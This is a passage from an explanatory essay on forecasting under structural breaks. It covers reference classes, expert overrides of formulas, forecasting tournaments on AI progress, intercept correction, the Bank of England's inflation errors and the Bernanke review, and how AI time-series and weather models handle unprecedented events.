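That warning disappears if the scores are averages. Gilboa and Schmeidler also consider a version that divides each score by the total similarity of the cases behind it. Signing then scores −2 / 1.3, or about −1.5, and waiting scores 4. The hundredfold drop in similarity cancels out, leaving these averages unchanged. A percentage forecast that weights past outcomes by similarity has the same defect, so it can look just as reliable when nothing in the record resembles the case.

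The theory also leaves open where the similarities come from. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong asked experts to supply them. The experts listed past situations resembling a current conflict, rated how similar each was, and matched each situation's outcome to one of the conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator then derived the forecast from those ratings, which kept the experts from biasing it toward an answer they favoured.

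Across eight conflicts, experts without the procedure picked the right outcome 32 percent of the time, little better than guessing. With it, they were right 46 percent of the time. Experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 percent of the time. They may have been better forecasters anyway, and eight conflicts is a small number. Still, the result suggests that a single vivid comparison is a warning sign, because an advisor that can find only one precedent for the neighbour probably knows less about the neighbour than one that can find several.

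### Training people to use comparison classes

Forecasting tournaments provide larger tests. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Barbara Mellers and colleagues trained some participants to look for reference classes, average several estimates and watch for common biases. The training improved these participants' calibration and their ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

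Welton Chang and colleagues studied four years of these tournaments in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016). The training took less than an hour, yet each year it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent compared with an untrained group. A forecaster who would have scored 0.200 without training would score between 0.178 and 0.188 with it. But comparison classes were one of several lessons in the training, and Chang and colleagues left separating their effects to later research.

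The gain also seems larger and steadier than what Schoenegger and colleagues got by telling language models to start from a base rate, possibly because the people could look up a frequency. But most of the tournament questions concerned the near future, so the gain doesn't show how well a reference class works after a structural break.

### The broken leg

The standard example of when to abandon a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that the professor has just broken a leg and is in a cast should obviously override the formula.

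Meehl's broken-leg example is persuasive because a broken leg is easy to verify and its effect is hardly in doubt. It is also rare enough that no formula would include it. Most reasons for overriding a formula are much weaker, and Meehl, who generally favoured formulas, worried that experts would find such exceptions far too often.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) compared experts with formulas across 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, while the experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent.

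Those studies mostly compared experts with formulas. A ministry that uses an AI advisor also needs to know what happens when an expert sees the formula's answer and changes it. Robert Fildes and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies where planners could adjust a computer's figure. On average, adjustments improved accuracy at three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, probably because planners had a definite reason for them, such as a promotion, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments helped much less often than downward ones, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

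The evidence from bail decisions looks less favorable to human judgment. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) found that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better. So some people can spot a real exception, but an organization can't assume that its own staff are among them. Sales and bail cases are also routine, and overrides might help more when conditions have changed since the formula's data were collected.

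The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) says that an unbiased assessment of a project's own risks should either match the reference class or provide very robust, reliable and clear evidence for the difference. Earlier reviewers of Tram Line 2 had applied much the same test. They would have accepted a smaller addition to the budget if the promoters had shown unusually good control of risks, but they found the case for this weak.

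Is the patron's departure a broken leg? Probably not by itself, since some governments survive without their patrons and many armies have gone unpaid without staging a coup. But a fact needn't be decisive to justify a large adjustment. Suppose that all 20 aged rulers who lost the army belong to the region's 400 country-years. Then 6 of the 12 years with a fall involved such a loss, compared with 14 of the 388 years without one. The loss is therefore about 14 times as common in the years with a fall:

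(6/12) ÷ (14/388) ≈ 14

Multiplying the regional odds of 12 to 388 by that factor gives odds of 3 to 7, or 30 percent, the same answer as the narrow class. When the records exist, adjusting a broad base rate for a fact is the same calculation as moving to a narrower class. The dispute between the outside and inside views starts when there are no such records. There are no statistics on cinema visits by professors in casts, so the observer relies on knowing how a broken leg affects movement. The ministry's equivalent would be knowing that foreign troops had guarded the ruler himself against the army.

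### What forecasters missed about AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) shows how well skilled people predicted a fast-changing subject. In 2022 it asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity, and some questions concerned near-term AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reviews the first 38 questions to resolve, out of 172. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

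| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results largely share one cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so multiplying the forecasts in each column exaggerates the failure. It gives a joint chance of about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the joint chance could be as high as the smallest figure in each column, 2.3 percent for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the experts. Both groups still expected too little progress, and the superforecasters did worse.

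A natural explanation is that superforecasters relied too much on base rates, and the record of their discussions partly supports this. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* collects the reasons the teams gave. One team reported that members who expected advanced AI soon were projecting from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while those who expected it later took "the long view", pointing to 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI that had often failed.

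However, that discussion concerned a far more capable system than these tests required, and the sceptics also argued from the details of the case. They expected training data to run short, the last part of the problem to be the hardest, and some tasks to need breakthroughs. Inside-view reasoning can make a forecast too cautious as easily as a base rate can.

The climate questions are evidence against the idea that forecasters generally lean toward the past. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. People who always relied on past frequencies would probably not have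 expected so much change.

Simple rules based on precedent also did well. Across the resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that moved slowly, which favours such rules. On the AI tests, predicting no change would have been badly wrong. The two kinds of precedent conflicted there, because the long record of disappointment suggested slow progress despite the fast progress in the latest scores.

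Base rates probably explain some of the misses, most plausibly the one on the Olympiad, where no AI had ever reached the gold-medal standard. Giving too little weight to a steep recent trend better explains the other three. An advisor that made this error would need to extrapolate trends better, and telling it to distrust the past would not help.

Later evidence fits this reading. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews the forecasts of 421 people, most of them fairly new to the field, who already expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, was 40 percent, and the best model scored 40.7. Their forecasts were too high on a programming test (88 percent against 80.9) and too low on a cybersecurity test (62 against 82), where some had not extended the existing trend. But extending a trend wasn't always enough. Many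 expected AI companies' revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. They were forecasting only one year ahead, which is easier than the task forecasters faced in 2022.

Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. An Open Philanthropy analysis of an earlier AI tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus found no overall bias in either direction.

A good record on near-term questions is not enough to decide whom to trust about events without precedent. In a companion post, Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion, with incentives to persuade, changed neither group's views much. Participants' accuracy on the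 questions that have resolved was almost uncorrelated with their views of the long-term risks.

### The dispute over unprecedented cases

Contributors to the forum LessWrong have argued for years about whether the outside view suits such questions. The economist Robin Hanson thinks it does, because people who picture a future technology in detail are prone to the same errors as people who picture a finished textbook, so they too should start from similar past cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, replies that the method has been shown to work on tasks such as student essays and Christmas shopping, where this year's case is almost a copy of last year's. He argues that it works when a new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. When it differs more, he says, people pick the class that suits their conclusion, which he calls "reference class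 tennis".

An argument about cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later, shows how people can put the same case in different reference classes. One contributor classed it with promises of eternal life, none of which has come true. Another classed it with treatments that rescue people whom doctors would once have considered dead, such as heart transplants, a class with a much better record. Both called this the outside view, and neither class gave grounds for rejecting the other.

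Part of the disagreement is over what "outside view" means. According to *Inside vs. outside view*, people also use the term for considering other people's opinions or looking at a problem from a third person's perspective. Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 that forecasters stop using it. If an advisor says it has taken the outside view, the ministry learns very little unless the advisor also names the past cases it used.

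Yudkowsky's test seems to describe correctly where the method has earned trust, but it doesn't establish that the inside view does better elsewhere. Almost every planner thinks their project is unlike the others, and false claims of novelty also do harm. A more useful reply is that forecasters don't have to pick one class. Several weak classes are likely to predict better than a single one, because their errors partly cancel out. In the Conversable Economist interview, Kahneman similarly advises forecasters to look at the statistics for more than one class and to think harder if those statistics conflict.

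The ministry's classes give different estimates, and averaging them does little to resolve the difference. The plain average of 2, 3 and 30 percent is about 12 percent, while averaging the odds geometrically, another common method, gives about 6 percent. Two reasonable forecasters could therefore start from the same classes and differ by a factor of two. Equal weights are also hard to defend when two of the three classes leave out both the troops and the army.

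One superforecaster in the LessWrong debate suggested starting with a model of how the outcome comes about and then finding reference classes for the model's parts. For example, the past prices of a fast-rising stock are weak evidence of its price in six months, but how far such stocks usually move in six months is more stable and has a usable record.

The ministry could divide its question in the same way. Suppose one unpaid army in four attempts a coup within a year, and half of all attempted coups succeed. The chance of a successful coup is then 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent. If the regional rate of 3 percent roughly covers the other ways the government could fall, and these are independent of a coup, the total chance of a fall is 1 − 0.875 × 0.97, or about 15 percent. Each part can be estimated from past cases, even if no earlier government faced them all together. The success rate is the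 most doubtful estimate, because the troops who might have defended the palace have gone home.

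## What a structural break does to a forecast

If the departure of the neighbour's foreign troops changed how often coups succeed, the old success rate is wrong and nobody knows the new one yet. Economists have worked out in detail what happens to forecasts after such a change. Their theory concerns series of numbers, such as inflation, rather than single events, such as the fall of a government, but in both cases the central mistake is to keep using an average that no longer applies.

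### Why a shift in the average does lasting damage

Forecasting models leave out relevant variables and misjudge how strongly one quantity responds to another. While the process being forecast stays the same, such faults mostly make the errors larger without pushing them all in one direction, so the errors roughly cancel over time, but they stop cancelling after a shift in the average. Economics Observatory, a website where economists answer questions from the public, names shifts in the long-run average or trend as the main sources of systematic forecast failure.

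Suppose a country's annual inflation, in percent, follows the rule

y(t) = m + 0.5 × (y(t−1) − m) + noise

Here m is the long-run average, half of any gap from it carries over to the next year, and the noise averages zero. For decades m has been 2, and a forecaster has fitted a model that matches the rule exactly. Then m moves to 6. The table leaves out the noise:

| Year after the shift | Actual inflation | Old model's forecast | Forecast of no change |
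|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5.75 | 3.75 | 5.5 |

The old model's forecasts stay too low even though it receives the correct figure every year. Next year's forecast starts from the latest figure and moves halfway back to 2, when it should move halfway to 6, so it is too low by (1 − 0.5) × 4 = 2. Forecasts for later years are worse because they depend more on the long-run average. The error is 3.5 three years ahead and approaches the full 4 further ahead.

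The crude rule in the last column recovers quickly because it has no long-run average to return to. But in stable periods its mean squared error is a third larger than the fitted model's.

A change in persistence harms the forecast much less. If m stays at 2 but 0.8 of any gap carries over instead of 0.5, the old model misses by 0.3 × (y(t−1) − 2). Its forecasts are too low when inflation is above 2 and too high when it is below, and these errors average zero.

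Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, showed mathematically how a structural break biases forecasts for systems of several economic series. They compared models that pull forecasts back toward a long-run relation with models that forecast only changes. If the long-run average shifts after the forecaster's last observation, both kinds are equally biased. If it shifted before then and growth rates are unaffected, only the models that pull forecasts back toward the long-run relation remain biased.

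They then fitted models to British wages, prices and unemployment up to the end of 1979 and forecast the years to early 1993. A deep recession and the Thatcher government's policies may have changed how the three were related. Wages grew by about 2 percent a quarter over the forecast period. The model with long-run relations had fitted the earlier data better than the model of changes, but it overpredicted wage growth by an average of 0.8 percentage points a quarter, about twice the other model's bias. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that a model will forecast well after a break.

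### Adding the last error to the next forecast

Forecasters have a simple remedy called intercept correction. If the model was 2 too low this year, they add 2 to next year's forecast. In the table, the forecast for the second year rises from 3 to 5, which matches the actual value.

The remedy has a cost because the last error contains noise as well as bias, and the forecaster can't tell them apart. The corrected forecast is exposed to last year's noise as well as next year's, which doubles the noise variance. If v is that variance and p is the probability that the shift has already happened, the expected squared errors are

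without correction: v + p × 2²
with correction: 2v

The correction is worth making when 4p is greater than v, where p is the chance of a break and v is the noise variance. With a noise variance of 1, it is worth making if the chance of a break is above 25 percent. With a variance of 4, it isn't worth making even if the break is certain.

It also can't help in the first year. The latest error then predates the shift and is only noise, so adding it raises the expected squared error from 4 + v to 4 + 2v. Only information from outside the series, such as news that a patron's troops were preparing to leave, could have prevented the first miss. An advisor that reads the news may do better here than a purely statistical model, provided it can judge what the news implies.

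Averaging several recent errors reduces the added noise, but the forecaster must wait for those errors to accumulate. Clements and Hendry tried both versions on the British data. The table below gives their approximate results for wages three years ahead, in percent. The last column combines the bias and the spread as the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Correction | Average overprediction | Spread of errors (standard deviation) | Overall error |
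|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| Last error | 3.2 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| Average of last four errors | 4.1 | 8.0 | 9.0 |

Adding the last error removed most of the bias and still made these forecasts worse overall. For wages one quarter ahead, both versions helped.

More elaborate methods of this kind sometimes do much better. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting*, by David Hendry and John Muellbauer, describes a decade in which Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility repeatedly predicted that productivity growth would recover. A model similar to the Office's, altered to adapt after shifts, had a typical error 75 percent smaller over the decade from 2010, though the economists who tested it already knew that productivity had disappointed. Hendry and Muellbauer add that the altered model assumes no further breaks and would have failed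 badly in 2020.

### How much of the old record to keep

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that discarding all data from before a known break can make forecasts worse. The old data bias the estimate, but an estimate from only a handful of new observations is very noisy.

Suppose the foreign ministry wants the current average number of strikes a month in the neighbouring country. It has 40 monthly counts from before the troops left and 4 from after. The counts are independent and vary around their average with a variance of 4. If the ministry estimates the average from some mixture of old and new months, then

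mean squared error = (share of old months × size of the break)² + 4 / number of months used

After a break of size 1, using all 44 months gives (40/44 × 1)² + 4/44, or about 0.92, while using only the new months gives 4/4 = 1.

| Months used | Break of size 1 | Break of size 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 new | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 new and 1 old | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 4 new and 4 old | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 4 new and 40 old | 0.92 | 3.40 |

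After the smaller break, even the full record gives a better estimate than the new months alone, and a short stretch of old data does better still. After the larger break, the full record is much worse. These figures measure the error in the estimated average. For a forecast of next month's count, each figure rises by 4 because of that month's own noise, so the small differences in the table matter less.

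The time since a break matters as much as its size. One month after the troops leave, the ministry has a single new count. A forecast from that count alone has a mean squared error of 4, while one from the full record has an error of about 3.9, even if the break is of size 2. So for a short while after a substantial break, the old record may still be the best guide available, because there is so little new data.

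Pesaran and Timmermann's general results agree with the example. A forecaster should keep more old data when the break is small, when few new observations exist, or when the series became noisier at the break, which makes the older observations more informative. They prove this under assumptions that real data often violate, and forecasters seldom know the date or size of a break. Pesaran and Timmermann propose, among other methods, averaging forecasts made from stretches of data of different lengths, so that the result doesn't depend on a single break date.

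### When people respond to a new policy

Some breaks happen because an institution acts on the forecast. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

The usual example is inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment, in percent, is

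5 − 0.5 × (inflation − the inflation people expected)

In the record, people expected 2 percent inflation, and in years when it reached 4 percent, unemployment fell to 4 percent. A government that sees only this pattern might hold inflation at 4 percent to keep unemployment down. The pattern was real, but it depended on people being surprised. Once they expect 4 percent, the difference between actual and expected inflation is zero, and unemployment returns to 5 percent.

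The ministry could make this mistake with its gas contract. Perhaps unpaid armies have rarely mutinied in countries whose gas exports kept flowing. If the ministry signs the contract to keep the neighbour's army quiet, the generals may conclude that threatening a mutiny brings in money, and threaten it more often. Even an advisor that had perfectly estimated the past relation between gas exports and mutinies would then give bad advice.

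AI systems that banks train on their own records face the same difficulty. *Toward Structured Financial Foundation Models* (Raman, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bank's data reflect its past rules, such as its credit limits, as well as its customers' behaviour. A system that can predict what happened under those rules can't necessarily predict what would follow a different decision. Hendry and Muellbauer recommend checking whether a model's equations stayed stable when policy changed in the past, which they consider relatively easy. This check is worthwhile, but less informative about a policy that nobody has tried.

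### The pandemic and the inflation of 2021 and 2022

Central banks combine statistical models with the judgment of experienced staff, and the pandemic made both harder to rely on. Hendry and Muellbauer report that British output, compared with a year earlier, swung from a fall of 28 percent to a rise of 25 percent, changes unmatched since 1860. Unemployment and wages barely responded because the government's furlough scheme supported jobs, so the usual relation between output and employment broke down.

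Then inflation rose far beyond the forecasts. In August 2021 the Bank of England predicted 2.5 percent inflation for the last quarter of 2022, but the actual figure was 10.7 percent (Millard, *Fixing forecasting at the Bank of England*). In the United States, inflation climbed from 1.4 to 7 percent during 2021, while the head of the Federal Reserve insisted for much of the year that the rise would be "transitory", according to Prospect. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reports that private economists surveyed around the end of 2021 expected US prices to rise about 4.3 percent over 2022, but prices had risen more than that by the middle of the year.

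A miss of 8 points doesn't by itself show that a model's relations have broken, because a sound model can miss badly when it is given the wrong energy price. Millard notes that nobody in August 2021 could have predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine the following February, which drove up energy prices. The later errors are a stronger sign of a break because the forecasts were repeatedly too low. Eastern Eye's *Bank of England admits years of 'repeatedly wrong' inflation forecasts* reports that since mid-2021 the Bank's forecasts had been too low by nearly two percentage points for inflation and almost three for wage growth.

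In the worked example, the old model's forecasts kept missing in the same direction, but a series of separate bad shocks would produce the same pattern. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve whom the Bank asked to review its forecasting, gave British members of parliament an explanation closer to separate shocks. According to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), he described a long series of shocks to energy and food prices from mid-2021 to mid-2022, and supply disruptions that lasted longer than most experts expected. Investors in oil markets, who stake billions on getting prices right, had not foreseen how long high prices would last either.

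The Bank's main model, COMPASS, nevertheless had the weakness that Clements and Hendry describe. It assumed that people's long-run inflation expectations always stay at the target, so its inflation forecasts eventually returned to 2 percent whatever had happened. Bernanke called this a shortcoming, but he didn't know whether it had influenced the Bank's decisions, since officials also watched surveys and financial markets. Hendry and Muellbauer are harsher. They think the Bank probably treated the surge as temporary because it had too much faith in stable expectations.

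The assumption was not entirely wrong, however. When Bernanke testified in May 2024, British inflation was coming back toward the target. COMPASS may have had roughly the right long-run average but implied much too fast a return to it. A forecaster who had decided in late 2022 that inflation would stay near 10 percent permanently would have made the opposite error.

It is also unclear whether another method would have done much better at the time. The Irish Times' *What we must still learn about the great inflation disaster* (2024) quotes Bernanke's finding that the surge was "largely, though not entirely, unanticipated by all the central banks". The Bank of England did better than the European Central Bank and Sweden's central bank, but worse than the central banks of Canada, Norway and New Zealand. Laura Coroneo's *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) finds that the Bank of England's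 inflation forecasts remained accurate relative to common benchmarks despite the large recent errors. Kanngiesser and Willems, two of the Bank's economists, find no bias overall in the inflation forecasts it has made since 2011.

That last result can hold even when forecasts miss in the same direction for years. If forecasts are half a point too high for eight years and two points too low for two years, the average error is zero. An organization that checks only its AI advisor's average error could miss such a failure while it is happening.

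### Would older data have helped?

The Bank doesn't estimate its models on data from the 1970s and 1980s, which leaves out the last great energy shock. Bernanke defended this choice to the committee, saying the structure of the economy has changed since then, though he thought policymakers should know the lessons of the period. Hendry and Muellbauer reply that a decade with war, an energy crisis and high inflation was potentially very relevant.

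By Hendry and Muellbauer's figures, commodity prices rose by 130 percent in 1974 and British inflation was 16 percent, while in 2022 energy prices rose by 170 percent and inflation, on the same measure, was 9 percent. Energy's role in the economy had been 50 percent larger in 1973, and wages had followed prices more closely. A forecaster who applied the old ratio to 2022 would have predicted far too much inflation, so the old record was useful mainly to someone who could adjust for what had changed. Hendry and Muellbauer's preferred model, which draws on about 150 years of data, captured the 2022 surge well but predicted too much inflation for 2023, partly because it assumed that wages would make up for 80 percent of the rise in prices, when they made up for only 60 percent.

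A language model was probably trained on a lot of text about the 1970s, which might help it identify a parallel that a model fitted to recent data would miss. Whether it would make the right adjustment is much less certain.

### What Bernanke recommended

Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, made 12 recommendations. *The Bernanke Review*, by Aikman and Barwell, reproduces them with the reactions of some 30 economists. Several call for basic maintenance, such as modern software and more staff time for the models. Central Banking's *Bernanke calls for total redesign of BoE forecasting* reports that he found "significant shortcomings" in the Bank's COMPASS model and wanted it replaced or thoroughly revamped. A new framework should no longer assume that long-run inflation expectations stay at the target, and should account more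 fully for supply problems.

The Bank based each new forecast on the previous one and made small adjustments by judgment. Bernanke warned that this habit can conceal changes in the structure of the economy. He also recommended that staff report large errors and their sources, and regularly discuss with policymakers whether the model itself needed changing. An intercept correction can conceal structural changes too, because a forecaster who adds 2 every year gets tolerable forecasts and may never ask why the model needs the addition.

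He also wanted the Bank to replace its fan charts with alternative scenarios, such as one in which inflation proves more persistent than the main forecast assumes. A fan chart is a graph whose shaded bands show the range of likely outcomes. Aikman objects that outsiders could check a fan chart by counting how often inflation fell within each band, while nobody has a clear way to hold the Bank to account for its scenarios. Hendry and Muellbauer add that a scenario is "worse than useless" if the model that produced it would break under the scenario's conditions. These objections are serious, but they would be weaker if the Bank attached probabilities to its scenarios.

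Bernanke doubted that his recommendations would have helped much in such an unusual episode. The Bank of England committed to acting on all 12 of them (Bank of England, 2024). One result is its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), which statistically examines the accuracy and bias of the Bank's forecasts.

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, argue that the Bank's errors, which kept growing in the same direction, contained enough information for it to correct its forecasts much sooner. Suppose an uncorrected model has been too low by 1, 2 and 3 points in successive quarters, and would be too low by 4 in the next. Adding the last error raises the next forecast by 3, which is still too little. Extending the trend in the errors raises it by 4. The same economists' column, *How the Bank of England could have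 avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation* (2025), concludes that switching rapidly from the first method to the second would have produced accurate forecasts.

The trend correction is risky at the turning point. If the next miss would have been only 2, it puts the forecast 2 points too high, compared with 1 point for the simple correction. Castle and colleagues also worked after the episode, when everyone knew the early errors were the start of something large. In 2021 the same errors could have been a brief disturbance, like many earlier energy shocks.

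### Whether newer AI models adapt faster

The models that failed in 2021 were mostly conventional ones, fitted to a few series from one country. By contrast, developers train a time-series foundation model once, on a very large collection of series from many fields. A user then supplies the recent history of a new series, and the model forecasts from that history without refitting. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting.

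On average this works well. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares three such models with older methods on GIFT-Eval, a broad benchmark, and all three had lower overall errors than every statistical or neural baseline it lists. But most series don't break in most periods, so average error is a poor measure of how well these models handle breaks.

*CLOUDADV* (2026), which uses such models to choose the size of rented computers, argues that a zero-shot model has no fitted parameters that can become stale when demand changes. This is a reason to expect faster adaptation. The claim is true of parameters fitted to the series being forecast, and not having them saves an organization the work of deciding when to refit. However, the history that the user supplies still mixes old and new observations, so Pesaran and Timmermann's choice arises with every forecast.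 The model also learned from its training data how quickly series usually return to normal, and the series being forecast may not follow that pattern.

Evidence from economic data suggests the advantage is limited. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) found that forecasts overshot just after a shock subsided and were slow to regain their earlier accuracy. After the pandemic, they stayed biased and their ranges were too wide. The models had kept forecasting as if the disruption were current when it was passing, which is the opposite of ignoring a break.

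Alexander Denev reports something similar for language models in *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters*, a 2025 article in the trade publication Risk.net. He says that models trained on as much old data as possible "can't really adapt", while a simple model with few parameters changes quickly. His firm tested foundation models from Google and Amazon, along with general chatbots, on inflation and found very large errors. The firm sells a competing forecasting product, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. The article also describes an experiment in which academics removed the language model from several forecasting systems, which did just as well without it. This suggests that the language model added nothing to forecasts made from numbers alone, but the experiment didn't test whether a language model helps by reading about the cause of a break.

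BlackRock, an asset manager, tried language models as forecasters and has turned its attention to online learning, in which a model updates itself as data arrive. Continuous updating doesn't remove the difficulty either. Raman and colleagues observe that a model that adapts quickly may forget relationships that still hold, while one that adapts slowly retains relationships that have ended, and that a change point may be visible only in retrospect.

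Better measurement would help settle the matter. *Position* (2026) proposes judging forecasting models by their time to recovery, the number of observations after a break before a model's error returns to normal. In the inflation example, the old model never recovers, while the corrected one recovers after a single observation, ignoring noise. Time to recovery would be a poor measure on its own, because a model that treated every odd observation as a break would recover fastest but forecast badly the rest of the time.

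Researchers are also trying to make the models adapt. Some methods update a model while it is in use, but *SWIFT* (2026) notes that these must wait for new observations, so they can't prevent the first error after a break. *SWIFT* instead adapts the model to each series before forecasting, using only the data available then. It can therefore respond sooner, but it can't adjust for a shift that has not yet appeared in the data.

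Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, proved that a transformer, the type of network behind most of these models, can in principle detect a change point in the data it receives and give less weight to what came before. The size of the network their proof requires depends on how much information it already has about the timing. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a network. When they gave existing models information about the change point, without retraining them, forecasts improved both for infectious disease and for market volatility around the Federal Reserve's interest-rate announcements. Evidently those models had not made full use of the break on their own. The ministry knows the day the last foreign soldier left, so it could supply that date too, but it would still have to judge whether the departure had changed anything.

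## Models trained on records, tested on events beyond the record

An advisor that knows when the foreign troops left still has to work out what their departure changes, and it can't learn that from the neighbour's own past. Some scholars think AI is bound to fail at this step because everything it has learned comes from the past. That claim is hard to test in politics, where close parallels are scarce, but weather researchers have tested it on hundreds of thousands of readings.

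### Prediction from data and reasoning from theory

Felin and Holweg, in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that AI is largely backward-looking and imitative, while people can look forward. Their argument has four main premises:

1. A language model learns which words tend to go together in text that people have already written.
2. It therefore has no test of truth except frequency, so whatever the text repeats most often comes out as true.
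3. People can hold a belief that the available data don't support, reason about what would cause what if it were right, and run experiments that produce new data.
4. New knowledge, and good decisions under uncertainty, depend on theories and experiments of this kind.

They conclude that a language model can't produce new knowledge except by chance. As evidence that people do more than absorb data, they point out that a child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years, while the models of early 2024 learned from about 13 trillion, roughly 350,000 times as many. Their example of theory guiding experiments is the Wright brothers, who knew which experiments to run because they had first identified the problems a flying machine had to solve (lift, propulsion and steering).

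They also imagine a language model trained on everything published by 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. They may well be right that it would deny that the Earth moves around the Sun, because Aristotle, Ptolemy and the textbooks fill most of that record. But the example is weaker evidence of a difference between AI and people than it seems, because most educated people in 1633 gave the same wrong answer. An advisor that sided with everyone who defied the consensus would have believed many cranks as well as Galileo.

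The strong conclusion, that AI can't produce new knowledge, is now false. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof was not in anyone's training text, and such a long chain of correct steps could not plausibly be a fluke. Felin and Holweg allowed that future systems might reason in ways that those of 2024 could not. Their second premise also leaves out training that rewards a model for being right, regardless of what the text repeats most often.

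A weaker version of the argument holds, because mathematicians can check a proof before anyone relies on it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that one unreleased model received about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9 percent. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. That success rate is excellent when someone can discard the other 91 percent. The foreign ministry can't check its answer before acting. It gets a 30 percent estimate that the government will fall and has to decide about the evacuation plan before it learns the outcome, and even the outcome won't show whether 30 percent was a good estimate. Mathematics also has no structural breaks, since a theorem proved in 1859 is still true.

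But the same difficulty affects human experts. An analyst with a theory about unpaid armies can't test it by experiment, the way the Wright brothers could test a wing in a wind tunnel. So it is still unclear whether forecasts from theory beat forecasts from data when events go beyond the record. Weather is one of the few subjects with strong forecasters of both kinds.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

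A physics-based weather model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and uses the equations of motion to calculate what happens next. An AI weather model has no such equations. It is a neural network trained on decades of reconstructed past weather, most often a dataset called ERA5, and it learns to turn the state of the atmosphere at one moment into the state some hours later:

state in 6 hours = network(state now)

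Feeding each output back into the model as the next input produces a forecast for several days. This works well on average. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* and report that Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading physics-based model on 90 percent of 1,380 measures.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested AI weather models on events beyond anything in their training data. They divided the world's land, excluding Antarctica, into 244,450 cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. They counted any reading beyond those limits in 2018 or 2020 as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991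 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

One heatwave can break the record in many neighbouring cells for days, so these heat records are not separate events. With two readings a day in every cell, only about one reading in 1,100 was a heat record, so a model could fail on all of them with hardly any effect on its average score.

The comparison was between HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, along with operational versions of the first two. Across all weather in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. But HRES did better on record heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times (how far ahead the forecast is made). The AI models also predicted too few records.

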